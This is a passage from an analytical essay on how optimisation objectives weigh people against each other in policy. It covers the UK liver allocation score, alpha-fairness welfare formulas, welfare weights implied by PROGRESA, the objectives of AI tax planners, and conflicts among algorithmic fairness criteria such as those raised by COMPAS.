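The scheme's early results were good. Allen and colleagues found that deaths on the waiting list fell significantly in the first two years, and that patients lived longer after joining the list, while survival after a transplant did not worsen. The Edinburgh researchers note that the scheme gave more livers to older patients and fewer to younger ones, and that death rates on the list became equal across ages. Someone who thinks fairness means an equal risk of dying while waiting could reasonably count that as a success.

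Later figures are less impressive. Of the adults who joined the list between March 2014 and March 2017, before the scheme began, 10 to 11 per cent died or became too ill for a transplant within a year. Under the scheme, the figure has varied by year from 6 to 12 per cent, so patients in at least one year did slightly worse than those before it. The pandemic disrupted some of those years.

It is also hard to tell how much of the early improvement came from the score. Narayanan and colleagues point out that the UK moved from regional to national sharing at the same time, which could have helped very sick patients in regions short of livers. A national scheme that ranked patients by need alone might have saved as many lives.

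The Edinburgh researchers compared the two age groups on three standard measures of liver disease severity, one British, one European and one American, and found no difference. Yet the British allocation score predicted twice as much benefit for the older group. Some older patients could score high enough to be likely to get an offer while their disease was still too mild to meet the minimum for joining the list, whereas many younger patients had to be extremely ill to score as high. The American and Eurotransplant systems did not prioritise by age.

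But this was a modelling study that calculated scores from one transplant unit's records and synthetic data, so it did not directly measure who received livers. The researchers also caution that short follow-up and biases in the waiting-list data may make the score's predictions inaccurate. People leave the waiting list when they get a transplant, so nobody observes how long they would have lived without one.

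The dispute became public in 2023, when the Financial Times investigated the scheme by following one patient's attempt to learn how it scored her. Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the newspaper that nobody under 45 could score high enough for priority, however ill they were. NHS Blood and Transplant replied that in three years 133 people aged 17 to 39 had received livers through the score, and another 285 in other ways.

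Those figures show that "nobody" was wrong, but not that younger patients had a fair chance. The score has led to a little over 300 transplants a year, so 133 in three years is roughly one in seven. Whether that is low depends on how many people under 40 were waiting and how ill they were. Two thirds of the younger recipients got their livers by routes that bypass the score.

One such route is for livers from donors whose hearts have stopped. These go to local centres, where doctors choose the recipient. PSC Support represents people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a disease often diagnosed in early adulthood. It calls this route a lifeline because doctors have some scope to make up for the score's effects (*NLOS*, its response to a later review). In effect, those doctors are correcting a national objective they cannot change.

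### An error about cancer

Some of the scheme's problems were plainly defects. In September 2019, an untested software change altered which patients appeared on the lists of offers for eight days before staff removed it. A much more serious defect affected patients with liver cancer.

Narayanan and colleagues report that the score predicted that a patient with cancer would survive longer without a transplant than an otherwise identical patient who did not have cancer. Because the program subtracts that prediction, having cancer lowered a patient's score. For most of the program's first three years, patients with cancer rarely received livers through it.

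The developers had fitted separate models to patients with and without cancer, and the two groups probably differed in ways the models did not capture. The developers also had far fewer cancer cases to learn from, with 660 registrations for liver cancer and 3,859 for chronic liver disease (NHS Blood and Transplant, 2020). By 2020 NHS Blood and Transplant's statisticians had 1,234 cancer registrations, and on 4 October 2022 the agency put new estimates into the score. In their 2025 statement, the patient groups were still asking whether the change had worked as intended.

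One reader of the essay by Narayanan and colleagues objected that the original ranking was less absurd than it looked. Citing a reply in The Lancet, the reader argued that young people with cancer often have more stable livers, and that early transplants can go badly for them because the cancer returns. This may justify giving some of them a lower priority. The disagreement is about medical facts that better data could settle, and nobody was arguing that the scheme should overestimate how long people with cancer would live.

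### Is the five-year limit an error too?

The five-year limit is harder to classify. Narayanan and colleagues report that in 2015 a patient group warned the health service that "Capping survival at five years in effect diminishes the benefits for younger patients". It added that younger patients had not yet had the chance to live their lives, and that long waits damaged their careers and families. Anyone who wants to maximise life-years should accept the complaint about the cap. But the point about lives not yet lived would favour a younger patient even if an older one stood to gain the same number of years.

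If the aim is to gain life-years, the five-year cap is a defect, because it leaves out most of the years that a young patient would gain. The developers chose five years because data for that period "were readily available" and data from longer follow-up were not, rather than because they thought the later years unimportant. The optimiser was therefore not working as intended, since the data were inadequate for the goal.

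The cap looks much better if the aim is to prevent deaths on the waiting list, because it keeps the score close to a measure of who will die soonest. The working group had to pursue both aims, so whether the cap made the scheme miss its goal depends partly on a value judgement about how much each aim should count.

The lack of long-term data has also become a weaker excuse for the cap. In 2025 the patient groups said that longer-term data had become available, and asked for more weight on the years beyond the cap. Once planners can extend the cap, they need to defend keeping it as it is.

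A planner could defend capping the score at five years. Predictions for the next five years are more reliable than predictions for the next thirty. An uncapped score would also put many people in their sixties behind almost everyone in their thirties, and would count against anyone with a disability or second illness that shortens life. A planner might think it wrong to penalise people for having fewer years left, and so choose the cap even with perfect data.

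The two invented patients help to separate the values involved. Urgency favours the 65-year-old, who has only a year to live. Life-years favour the 30-year-old, who would gain 32 years from a transplant, against 9 for the 65-year-old. The idea that everyone should have a fair share of life also favours the 30-year-old, because the 65-year-old has already lived more than twice as long. If the 30-year-old had another illness and would gain only eight years, life-years would favour the 65-year-old, but the fair-share principle would still favour the 30-year-old. Someone who thinks age should play no part would reject the fair-share principle altogether. With better predictions, planners could work out which patient each principle favours, but they would still have to choose between the principles.

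The use of age as an input is a separate problem from the cap. If older patients die much sooner than younger ones with the same test results, the score's prediction is accurate, though people can still object to ranking patients partly by age. If older patients do not die much sooner, the prediction is wrong, and the scheme has another defect like the one about cancer. Extending the cap would not correct that prediction, and the score would still leave out the years beyond the cap if age were removed from the inputs.

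Narayanan and colleagues suggest that the health service could collect better data, stop using age, or add a constraint that keeps the mix of recipients' ages roughly in line with what society thinks is right. The constraint would be the most direct way to help younger patients, but someone would have to decide what mix is right. The scheme already has a similar rule for variant syndromes. The agency sets their one-in-ten share to match the proportion of new patients who have them, regardless of benefit scores.

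### The review

NHS Blood and Transplant opened a formal review of the scheme to the public in early 2025, and the British Liver Trust's *Your voice matters* (2025) invited patients to contribute that March. The agency presented draft recommendations to patients and charities on 23 September, as announced in PSC Support's *NLOS* (2025).

According to PSC Support's response to the draft, the committee recommended a score based on need, which would include quality of life and more clinical factors than the older British severity score. It also recommended that the scheme stop using age as an unadjusted variable, that patients be able to appeal, and that the agency provide a tool for calculating scores.

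Scoring patients by need would change the objective and make the cap unnecessary, because years after a transplant would not count at all. It could still help many younger patients, because the Edinburgh study found the two age groups equally ill on the standard measures. It might also sacrifice little, since predicted survival with a transplant differed by only 26 days between the groups. But the decades a young patient could gain would still not count, so part of the 2015 complaint would remain. If older patients do die sooner at the same level of illness, a score that ignored this could also let more of them die waiting.

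Manas (2025) reported in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the committee had finished its work by December 2025. Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford were to lead the work of putting its recommendations into practice. Rowe had co-written the critical papers on cancer and age, and Mumford heads studies of organ donation and transplantation at NHS Blood and Transplant. The agency's *Summary from Statistics and Clinical Research* (2025) records that its statisticians were already examining what effects the recommendations would have.

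The agency does not appear to have changed the benefit score in 2026, though it revised its procedure for registering patients with unusual liver conditions from 17 March. On 2 December it announced that children would get much higher priority for suitable adult hearts from the following week, after doctors and families protested that children were waiting five times longer than adults, according to The News International's *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash* (2026). Changes to the liver scheme may come more slowly. PSC Support complained in 2025 that the agency had still not made some changes to the scheme agreed more than five years earlier.

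## How an objective weighs one person against another

The five-year cap in the liver score shifted priority from younger patients to older ones, apparently without anyone intending it. Planners can also choose openly how to weigh people against one another, by writing a social welfare function. This formula combines numbers for how well off each person is into one number for the whole society, which the optimiser then maximises.

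The simplest social welfare function adds up everyone's welfare. Another ignores everyone except the worst-off person, and looks for the best minimum. A family of formulas known as alpha-fairness runs from one to the other. For each person with welfare u, the planner works out

u^(1 − α) / (1 − α)

and adds up the results. (When α is exactly 1 this would mean dividing by zero, so the logarithm of u takes its place.) The planner picks α, which sets how much extra weight goes to people who are worse off. If one person has half the welfare of another, a small gain to the first counts 2^α times as much. With α at 0, everyone's gains count equally and the formula is a plain total. With α at 1, the poorer person's gain counts double, and with α at 2 it counts four times as much. As α grows without limit, the formula ends up ranking options by the best minimum.

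### Two towns and one budget

Suppose Town A has a welfare of 100, Town B has a welfare of 200, and a government has 100 units of budget to divide between them. Each unit adds 1 to A's welfare or 2 to B's, perhaps because B already has the staff to use the money well. If A gets x units and B gets the rest, A ends up at 100 + x and B at 400 − 2x.

The total is then 500 − x. Each unit given to A lowers it by one, so maximising the total means giving A nothing. Maximising the minimum means giving A everything, because A stays behind B until the last unit brings both to 200. The log rule (α = 1) falls in between. Since B gets twice as much out of each unit, moving a unit to A is worthwhile only while a gain to A counts more than twice as much as an equal gain to B. Under the log rule, this holds until B is twice as well off as A, with B at 300 and A at 150.

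| Rule | Units to A | Welfare of A | Welfare of B | Total | Price of fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest total (α = 0) | 0 | 100 | 400 | 500 | 0% |
| Log rule (α = 1) | 50 | 150 | 300 | 450 | 10% |
| Best minimum (α without limit) | 100 | 200 | 200 | 400 | 20% |

The price of fairness is the share of the largest possible total that a rule gives up. The log rule gives up 50 out of 500, or 10 per cent.

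Setting α to 2 gives A about 76 units, but any α up to one half gives A nothing. A planner could therefore truthfully say that the formula gives extra weight to the worse-off town and still send every unit to B.

The price of fairness is a useful figure, but it assumes that the total is what matters. Someone who cares about the worse-off town could equally calculate a price of efficiency, which is 50 per cent here because the plan with the largest total leaves A at 100 when it could have had 200. The price of fairness also depends on what the total includes. If the planner counts only the welfare that the budget adds, and not what the towns already had, the same three plans have prices of 0, 25 and 50 per cent.

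Which rule people prefer also depends on the facts. If each unit added 10 in B instead of 2, the largest total would be 1,300. The log rule would cut A's share to 10 units, but the best minimum would still give A all 100, making the total 69 per cent lower than the largest possible. Many people who like the best minimum in the first version of the example will not like it here.

*Growth versus equity in a stochastic multiplicative wealth model* (2026) uses the same family of formulas, which economists call Atkinson welfare, to find the best tax rate in a model where taxes slow growth. For a given aversion to inequality, the best rate is lower when taxes discourage production more or the state wastes more of the revenue. Two people who agree on α can therefore still disagree about the best tax rate if they expect taxpayers to behave differently.

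### A floor under Town A

Now suppose the government goes back to maximising the total, but adds a constraint that A must reach at least 130. The program gives A only the 30 units needed to reach 130. B ends up at 340, and the total is 470, which is 6 per cent less than without the constraint.

The program stops there because the next unit would still do more good in B, and the problem no longer requires giving it to A. Laufer and colleagues observe that optimal solutions tend to "bump up against" constraints like this. Their example is a profit-maximising housing developer who must include a minimum number of rent-stabilised flats and so includes only that number. Group fairness criteria, which require similar decisions or errors across groups, are often imposed as constraints too.

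Whether this is a fault depends on where the 130 came from. If it is what A needs for clean water and a doctor, stopping there may be reasonable. If a committee picked it as a rough way of saying that A matters, the program applies it far too strictly, because it forbids 129 and counts 131 as no better than 130.

Unlike a floor, a value in the objective can be traded off against other gains. When a unit adds 10 to welfare in B, the log rule cuts A from 50 units to 10. The floor stays at 30 units, even though it now reduces total welfare by 270 units, about a fifth of the largest total. A floor therefore suits a right, such as a Boston pupil's claim to a bus with a wheelchair lift, better than an interest that people would happily trade away.

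Constraints can also conflict. Floors of 180 for A and 260 for B would need 110 units of budget, more than is available, so no plan can meet both and the government has to decide which floor not to meet. An objective doesn't have this problem, since some option always scores best.

Laufer and colleagues also compare two ways of running city buses. A city can hire private companies, which maximise profit while providing an agreed level of service to poor neighbourhoods, or have a public agency maximise access within a budget. Both arrangements account for access and money, but the companies have no reason to provide more than the agreed service, and the agency has no reason to leave any of its budget unspent. So planners who want more than the minimum of something should put it in the objective.

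Kloumann and Tygert (2020), in *An optimizable scalar objective value cannot be objective*, would rather have society set boundaries, as the law does, than pick one number to maximise, because boundaries hold up better when people disagree or cheat. They allow an exception where too many people push at the boundaries. That exception is large when AI optimises policy, because an optimiser pushes at every boundary that limits its score.

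### Reading the weights backwards

Someone who saw A get 50 units and knew what a unit does in each town could work out that the government valued a gain to A twice as much as a gain to B. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) do the same with real policies in *What Do Policies Value?* They start from who got the benefit and how much each person gained, and work back to the welfare weights that would justify the choice.

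Their main case is PROGRESA, which Mexico's government launched in 1997 to give cash to poor families. The payments averaged 197 pesos a month, then about $20. Within poor communities, officials ranked households by a poverty score based on factors such as income, housing, occupation and indigenous language. They also randomly chose 320 of 506 villages to join in 1998 and made the other 186 wait until 2000, so that researchers could measure the effect of the payments by comparing the two groups.

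The method has two steps. The first uses the experiment to predict how much each household would gain in consumption, in its young children's health and in school attendance. The second assumes that the policy valued helping a household at

welfare weight × (the sum of each gain × the importance of that outcome, plus a fixed value for getting the money at all)

and looks for the weights that best fit the actual ranking, allowing for some random error. In the results below, which are in logarithms, a plus sign means that the policy favoured households with that characteristic.

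| Characteristic | Place in the ranking | Implied welfare weight |
|---|---|---|
| Indigenous | +0.61 | −0.17 |
| Higher income (log) | −0.24 | −0.19 |
| One more person in the household | +0.12 | +0.10 |
| Head of household finished middle school | −1.01 | −0.73 |

In the first row, indigenous households ranked well ahead of otherwise similar ones despite a lower implied weight. They gained much more from the money, especially in consumption, and their lead in the ranking was smaller than those larger gains alone would have justified. Björkegren and colleagues put the implied weight of indigenous households 17.4 per cent below that of other households (converting the logarithm exactly gives 16 per cent). A policy that weighted every household equally would have ranked indigenous households much higher still, at +1.99 instead of +0.61.

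As VoxDev's *The hidden values in government policy decisions* (2026) points out, a critic who complained that PROGRESA favoured indigenous people would therefore have had an incomplete view of the programme. When Björkegren and colleagues surveyed Mexican residents in 2023, the typical respondent wanted to give indigenous households slightly more weight than others. The government's revised 2003 score did imply a small positive weight.

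The result rests on several assumptions:

- Some characteristics affect how much a household gains but not how much the policy values it. Björkegren and colleagues assume this about fine details of who lives in the house, such as the number of women aged 20 to 34. Without some assumption of this kind, nobody could separate the two.
- Every household costs the same to help. This is nearly true, because almost all of those in the study qualified for close to the maximum payment.
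- The program had no other effects that officials cared about.
- The predicted gains are right, even for the 14 per cent of households that were not eligible and so never received the money.
- Consumption matters in proportion, so that a 10 per cent rise is worth the same to a rich household as to a poor one.

The last of these choices, counting consumption in proportions, matters a great deal. When Björkegren and colleagues counted it in pesos instead, the weight on indigenous households turned positive, though it was still much smaller, relative to the other weights, than the ranking would suggest. Leaving consumption out also made the weight positive. Counting in proportions makes a peso worth more in a poor household than in a rich one, so the measure of benefit already favours the poor and leaves less for the welfare weight to explain. The finding that the program favoured indigenous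 households less than it seemed to is fairly solid, but the finding that it undervalued them is not, because it depends on counting consumption in proportions.

An implied weight also doesn't show what policymakers intended. The people who built the score classified households as poor or not by income, then looked for characteristics that predicted the classification. They were trying to identify poverty, and probably nobody discussed how much an indigenous family's welfare should count. In the two towns, a government that gives A 30 units to meet the floor appears to value A's gains at twice B's, since at that point it is giving up two units of welfare in B for each one in A. A government using the log rule gives A 50 units, which implies the same two-to-one weight, so the weight alone would not show whether a government had weighed the towns against each other or only met a floor.

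### Need or benefit

PROGRESA targeted need, as most aid programs do. The alternative is to target benefit, giving the money to whoever will gain most from it. In the two-town example, A has the greater need and B would benefit more, so the choice between the rules depends largely on whether need or benefit should count.

Targeting aid at those who will benefit most can also mean targeting the poorest. PROGRESA's effect on consumption was larger for households with lower incomes, so a policy that valued only consumption would have given the poor even higher priority than the actual policy did. But a policy that valued only schooling would have favoured richer households. Officials who want to target aid at those who will benefit most therefore still have to specify what kind of benefit they mean.

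Need is easier to measure than benefit, because officials can measure poverty with a survey, whereas measuring benefit takes something like PROGRESA's experiment. But VoxDev cites research finding that the people who gain most from a cash transfer are not always the poorest, and where that is so, a program aimed at need does less good than it could. A government may well accept that loss too for the sake of fairness.

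### What researchers told AI tax planners to maximise

Taxes raise the same questions for a whole economy, since they affect both how much people produce and who keeps it. In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2022) had an AI planner set income tax rates for a small simulated world and share the revenue equally. Four or ten AI workers gathered wood and stone, traded them and built houses. The planner and the workers all learned by trial and error, and some high earners learned to shift their income between years to pay less tax.

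The researchers gave the planner two objectives in separate runs. The first was the workers' average utility (how much they valued their income, less the effort of earning it), with each worker's utility divided by their pre-tax income. The second was equality multiplied by productivity. With four workers, the planner beat economist Emmanuel Saez's standard formula for optimal taxes by more than 8 per cent on the first objective and 12 per cent on the second.

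Changing the objective also changed which of the human-designed taxes looked better. The Saez formula always beat a simplified version of the American federal income tax on the first objective, but often lost to it on the second. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the welfare ranking depends on the welfare function and on the assumption that taxpayers can respond only in the ways the simulation included. Zheng and colleagues say that nobody should apply their conclusions to the real world.

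They call the first objective utilitarian, but utilitarians traditionally count everyone's utility equally. This objective divides utility by income, so the utility of a worker who earns 10 coins counts ten times as much as that of one who earns 100. The utility formula already gives less credit for each extra coin as a worker gets richer, so the objective favours the poor in two ways. *LLM Economist*, a 2025 project that tests taxes on language models playing taxpayers, uses the same weights. In one version, the taxpayers also lose utility if they disapprove of the tax they pay, so an entrepreneur's resentment of redistribution can by itself pull the planner towards lower taxes.

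Equality multiplied by productivity has become a common objective. *Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning* (2025) uses it to score a planner in the AI Economist's simulated world, and reports that a rival method did worse because it gave up too much productivity for equality. A government that cared more about equality might have preferred the rival. In *TaxAgent*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2025) had a language model set taxes for 50 simulated households and judged the results by a similar product of equality and productivity. They present this as a way to design policy without "contentious welfare calculations".

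But multiplying equality by productivity is a welfare calculation, and a fairly radical one. Researchers usually measure equality as one minus the Gini index, scaled so that it runs from 0 to 1. For the two towns, multiplying that by the total gives exactly twice the welfare of the worse-off town. The plan with the largest total, for instance, has an equality of 0.4 and a total of 500, so the product is 200, or twice A's 100. Maximising the product therefore leads to the same plan as maximising the worse-off town's welfare, which is to give A everything. With more people, if the planner measures equality and output on the same incomes, the product is a sum of incomes weighted by rank, with the most weight on the poorest person's income and none on the richest person's.

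A small technical change can shift these weights. In *Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Group Tax Game*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) simulate governments that compete for capital, each of which maximises equality (one minus the Gini index) multiplied by the logarithm of output. They take the logarithm to keep the numbers small so that learning stays stable, but it also makes output matter much less. If output is 1,000, a 10 per cent rise in output raises the objective by only 1.4 per cent, while a 10 per cent rise in equality raises it by 10 per cent. If the same output is expressed as 1,000,000 in a smaller currency unit, the 1.4 per cent falls to 0.7. Switching from pounds to pence would therefore make these governments give equality more weight, which surely nobody intended.

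*ADAGE* (2025) gives its government the broader aim of maximising households' welfare over their lifetimes. The taxes it learned raised welfare a good deal compared with a free market by leading people to work less. That could be an improvement by most people's standards, but a finance ministry that measured success by output would have rejected the policy.

### Values that may not share a scale

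All of these formulas need welfare numbers that mean the same thing for different people, and planners rarely have them. If the analysts had measured B's welfare in units twice as large, it would have started at 100 and each unit of budget would have added 1. Every split would then have the same total, and the best minimum would give A 50 units instead of 100. The log rule would still give A 50, because doubling or halving one town's scale doesn't affect its result. But its result does depend on where zero is. If the analysts had kept the original units and started both towns 100 points higher, the log rule would have given A only 25 units, while the other two rules would have given the same splits as before.

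Some people think that better measurement would not solve the problem, because things like health, education and liberty have no common scale at all. Kloumann and Tygert similarly argue that fairness "is not just a number", because one number cannot capture people's different values or the conflicts between even the main ideas of equity.

Philosophers have a way to test whether options can always be valued on a common scale. Suppose a minister cannot say whether a new clinic for Dean would be better or worse than a new school. If the two were equal in value, adding one more nurse to the clinic would make it the better option. If the minister still cannot say, then the clinic and the school were not equal, and neither was clearly better. No pair of numbers can describe that, because two numbers are either equal or one is larger. A defender of common scales can answer that the minister doesn't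 know which is better, just as someone might not know which of two distant hills is higher even though one of them must be. It is hard to see what would settle this disagreement.

The more practical reply is that the minister has to build something, and any way of dividing a budget implies weights, as PROGRESA's ranking did. A government that refuses to compare health with education therefore makes the comparison anyway, without examining it.

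This is partly right, but the weights describe what the government did without showing that it had a common scale in mind, or that one exists. Kloumann and Tygert point out that one can describe any outcome as the maximum of some function, by scoring whatever happened as 1 and everything else as 0. Similarly, a method that allows for random error will produce weights for nearly any ranking, including one that officials made with no consistent principle.

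Implied weights are still worth calculating, because they can expose waste. Suppose one department gives up ten units of welfare in B for each unit it adds in A, while another gives up only two. If the first moves a little money from A to B and the second moves a little from B to A, B can end up eight units better off with no loss to A. Even someone who thinks there is no correct rate of exchange between A and B has a reason to object to using two at once.

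### Does prediction favour utilitarians?

In their essay on the liver scheme, Narayanan and colleagues make the related complaint that predictive logic "bakes in a utilitarian worldview", meaning one that seeks the most good for the greatest number. Many people feel that a patient born with liver disease deserves more help than one who drank heavily, and some donors would like to help someone from their own community. A system that ranks people by predicted gains has no obvious way to account for either view, and no committee would want to decide how many points a drinker should lose. Narayanan and colleagues do not oppose utilitarian rules as such, but they think societies should adopt them through a democratic process and not because they are convenient.

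The claim is too strong if taken literally, because the planner can still choose what to do with the predicted outcomes. In *Data-Automated Policy Learning for Nonlinear Welfare*, Ai, Wu and Zhang (2026) show how to use data to learn policies with quite different aims, such as a lower Gini index, a larger share of income for the poorer half, or fewer days back in hospital for the patients who fare worst.

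The claim holds up better as a description of what usually happens. Ai and colleagues note that most research on learning policies still maximises an average. One technical reason is that a program can then estimate the gain from treating each person separately and add up the results. With a Gini index, the value of treating one person depends on how everyone else does, which in turn depends on the policy, so the program has to estimate everything together. Averages are easier to use, so analysts in a hurry will tend to choose them.

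These newer aims also judge a policy only by its outcomes. A Gini index does not include whether someone drank, was born ill or was promised a liver last year. Planners could include such facts, since welfare weights can depend on any characteristic, and PROGRESA's appeared to depend on schooling and household size. They mostly don't because someone would have to write the number down and defend it in public. But a committee that declines to set a penalty for drinking is still choosing a penalty of zero. Zero may well be right, because addiction is an illness and doctors are poor judges of character, but the committee should have to defend it like any other number.

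## Why passing a fairness test does not settle whether a policy is fair

Officials seldom write down how much one person's welfare should count relative to another's. More often they apply a group fairness criterion, a clear pass-or-fail test of whether a system's decisions or errors are similar across groups such as races or sexes. There are several such criteria, and a system that meets one will usually fail another. Even a system that meets most of them can serve a policy that people have good reason to oppose.

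### Tests that conflict

Suppose a city uses a program to choose which welfare applications to investigate. The program screens 100 applications from each of two groups. Serious errors appear in 50 of the applications from group A and 20 of those from group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, with an error | 40 | 16 |
| Flagged, without an error | 10 | 4 |
| Not flagged, with an error | 10 | 4 |
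| Not flagged, without an error | 40 | 76 |

Researchers would commonly apply three criteria to these counts:

- Statistical parity requires the program to flag the same share of each group. It flags 50 per cent of A and 20 per cent of B, so it fails.
- Predictive parity, or sufficiency, requires a flag to be right equally often. It is right 80 per cent of the time in both groups, so the program passes.
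- Equal error rates, or separation, require the program to miss the same share of the people with errors and wrongly flag the same share of the people without. It misses 20 per cent in both groups, but it wrongly flags 10 of the 50 blameless applicants in A (20 per cent) and 4 of the 80 in B (5 per cent), so it fails.

A blameless applicant in A is therefore four times as likely to face an investigation as one in B, though nobody needs to have been prejudiced. In both groups the program makes one wrong flag for every four right ones. Group A has more errors to catch, so it gets more wrong flags, and it has fewer blameless people to share them. The arithmetic is

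share of blameless people flagged = (people with errors ÷ people without) × (wrong flags ÷ right flags) × (share of errors caught)

which gives 1 × ¼ × 0.8 = 20 per cent for A and ¼ × ¼ × 0.8 = 5 per cent for B. The city could even things up by wrongly flagging 16 people in B, but then a flag in B would be right only half the time. Green (2022), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, notes that the conflict disappears only if the predictions are perfect or both groups have the same base rate, meaning the same share of people with errors.

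This conflict became famous in 2016 through COMPAS, a program that many American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants who were not rearrested within two years, Black defendants were 1.9 times as likely as white ones to have been labelled high risk. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk label meant a similar chance of reoffending for both races. Both were right about the numbers, and both measures matter, the first to a defendant who could be wrongly labelled and the second to a judge who needs the label to mean the same thing for everyone.

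### Merit and the decision-maker's goal

Predictive parity and equal error rates both compare people who are alike in one respect, such as whether their applications contain errors. Kasy and Abebe (2020), in *Fairness, Equality, and Power in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, call this respect "merit" and point out that it is whatever the decision-maker cares about, such as productivity for an employer or the chance of reoffending for a court.

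In their notation, W is the decision (1 if the person is selected, 0 if not), M is the person's merit, c is the cost of selecting someone, X is what the decision-maker can observe, and A is the person's group. The decision-maker maximises

μ = E[W · (M − c)]

where E means the average over everyone. The best rule is to select people whenever their expected merit, given X, is greater than c. Predictive parity requires that

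π = E[M | W = 1, A = 1] − E[M | W = 1, A = 0] = 0

or in words, that the selected people in each group have the same average merit.

Now suppose that merit is either 1 or 0, c is between the two, and the decision-maker can predict everyone's merit perfectly. The best rule selects exactly the people whose merit is 1. Their average merit is 1 in both groups, so π is zero however many people the rule selects from each group. A perfect version of the welfare program would pass even though it flagged 50 people in A and 20 in B. It would also have equal error rates, because it would make no errors. Kasy (2024) adds in *Algorithmic Bias and Racial Inequality* that the conflicts between leading fairness criteria fade as decisions approach maximum profit.

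According to Kasy and Abebe, a decision-maker can then fail the test in only three ways: by not maximising the objective (as when a prejudiced employer turns down productive workers), by measuring merit badly, or by predicting it imperfectly. In each case the decision-maker does worse than it could with better motives or information. So the test can show that a system falls short of its objective, but not whether the objective is just.

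The result does not hold in general if merit comes in degrees, because one group's selected members may then have more merit on average than the other's, even if the decision-maker knows everything. It also does not cover statistical parity, a test that ignores merit and that the perfect welfare program would fail. But passing that kind of test does not settle whether a policy is fair either. Boston's school timetable would have spread the best start times evenly across racial groups, and the NAACP still objected to it.

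### What the tests leave out

Kasy and Abebe mainly object that these criteria accept any inequality that merit explains, wherever the differences in merit came from. One of their examples works roughly as follows, with invented numbers. An employment agency offers training to anyone with a better than even chance of finding work afterwards. In one group of 100 people, 80 would find work, and in another group of 100, 60 would. If officials know only which group each person belongs to, all 200 qualify and get a place. The agency then fails predictive parity, because trainees from one group find work more often than those from the other. With perfect forecasts, it trains only the 140 who would find work, and it passes. The other 60 get no training, and 40 of them come from the group with worse prospects.

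The example is a little unfair to the agency, which now has money for 60 more places and could spend it on something that would help those people more. But the test would give the same result if the agency spent nothing on them.

The criteria also cover only the algorithm's decisions, not how well off people already are. In another example, members of one group start with an income of 1 and members of the other start with nothing. A job adds 1 to a person's income, and half of each group is qualified. A subsidy leads employers to hire everyone in the poorer group but only the qualified people in the richer one.

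| | Income with the subsidy | Income without it |
|---|---|---|
| Richer group, qualified | 2 | 2 |
| Richer group, unqualified | 1 | 1 |
| Poorer group, qualified | 1 | 1 |
| Poorer group, unqualified | 1 | 0 |

Employers fail predictive parity with the subsidy and pass without it. Abolishing it makes hiring "fair" and leaves the poorest people with nothing.

Finally, the criteria compare groups, so they don't measure inequality within them. Suppose one group has workers with merit 0, 1, 2 and 3 in equal numbers, the other has equal numbers with merit 1 and 2, and the wage is 0.7. If an employer hires everyone whose merit is at least the wage, the average merit of those hired is 2 in the first group and 1.5 in the second, which fails a test that requires equal averages. The employer can pass by no longer hiring the workers with merit 1 in the second group. Half of the second group then loses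 work, and nobody in the first group gains any.

Kasy and Abebe also applied their argument to the COMPAS data, comparing the actual scores with two alternatives. One shifted scores by a point in favour of Black defendants and against white ones, and the other predicted reoffending perfectly.

| Scores | High-risk defendants who reoffended (Black, white) | Average days in jail (Black, white) |
|---|---|---|
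| Adjusted by race | 67%, 55% | 49, 37 |
| Actual | 64%, 60% | 53, 29 |
| Perfect | 100%, 100% | 66, 43 |

Predictive parity improves with each row, while the racial gap in jail time rises from 12 days to about 23 and then stays there. Perfect prediction adds little to the gap between races but greatly increases inequality among defendants overall. These figures are illustrations at best, because they depend on the assumption that nothing outside the data affects both a defendant's score and time in jail. Abebe and Kasy (2021) call that assumption "not credible" in their slides, *Fairness, equality, and power in algorithmic decision making*.

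Instead of the usual tests, they propose asking how introducing an algorithm changes inequality or welfare across the whole population, including people it never scores, and who gets to pick the objective. To study the second question, they infer welfare weights from a system's decisions, much as Björkegren and colleagues did for Mexico's cash payments.

Asking about inequality still requires value judgements. In Kasy and Abebe's own guide, auditors begin by choosing which outcome matters, how to measure inequality in it, and whose outcomes to include. An auditor who counts only days in jail and one who also counts crimes against the defendants' neighbours could reach opposite conclusions about the same program.

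### When a fairness constraint hurts everyone

Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023), in *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, show that imposing fairness criteria as constraints can leave every group worse off. Their example is diabetes screening in the United States. Research suggests that a patient typically benefits from a test if their risk of having the disease is above 1.5 per cent. They estimated that risk from survey data on 18,000 people and tried three constraints.

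One constraint was to leave race and ethnicity out of the model. The model then underestimated the risk for Asian, Black and Hispanic patients and overestimated it for white patients. Nearly 14 per cent of Asian patients would have missed a test they could expect to benefit from, and about 9 per cent of white patients would have had one that did them more harm than good. A second constraint was to screen the same share of each group, which meant testing white patients with a risk above about 1 per cent but Asian patients only above about 2.5 per cent. A third, that the program miss the same share of diabetics in each group, led to nearly the same thresholds. In all three cases, some white patients would have had needless tests and some Asian patients would have missed useful ones.

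This is a strong argument against equality of error rates in medical screening, but a weaker one for fraud checks or bail. The 1.5 per cent threshold is the point at which a test benefits the patient, so the program's objective and the patient's interest are the same, and any constraint that moves the threshold harms patients. A court that jails a defendant to prevent crime is not trying to benefit the defendant, so a constraint on its decisions may well help the person it would have jailed.

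It is also weaker where resources are scarce. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues simulated a city that spends $10,000 on rides to court so that people are not jailed for missing a hearing. Black residents live farther away, so their rides cost more. Spending the money as efficiently as possible gets 730 more people to court but gives Black residents about 30 per cent of the rides. Giving them half the rides gets 710 more people to court. When the researchers put a similar choice to 144 Americans, only 19 per cent picked the most efficient plan. A fairness constraint here means that fewer people get to court, but most respondents accepted that for a more balanced split of rides.

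### Counting the welfare of the people decided about

Two papers from the 2026 conference on fairness, accountability and transparency (FAccT) make this difference between the two parties' interests explicit. In *Fairness vs Performance*, Wilms and Heitz (2026) assign each possible outcome one value for the decision-maker and another for the person affected. For a treatment with severe side effects, for instance, the person's values might be +1 if ill and treated, −1 if healthy and treated, and 0 if untreated. Statistical parity is then the special case in which being selected is worth the same to everyone.

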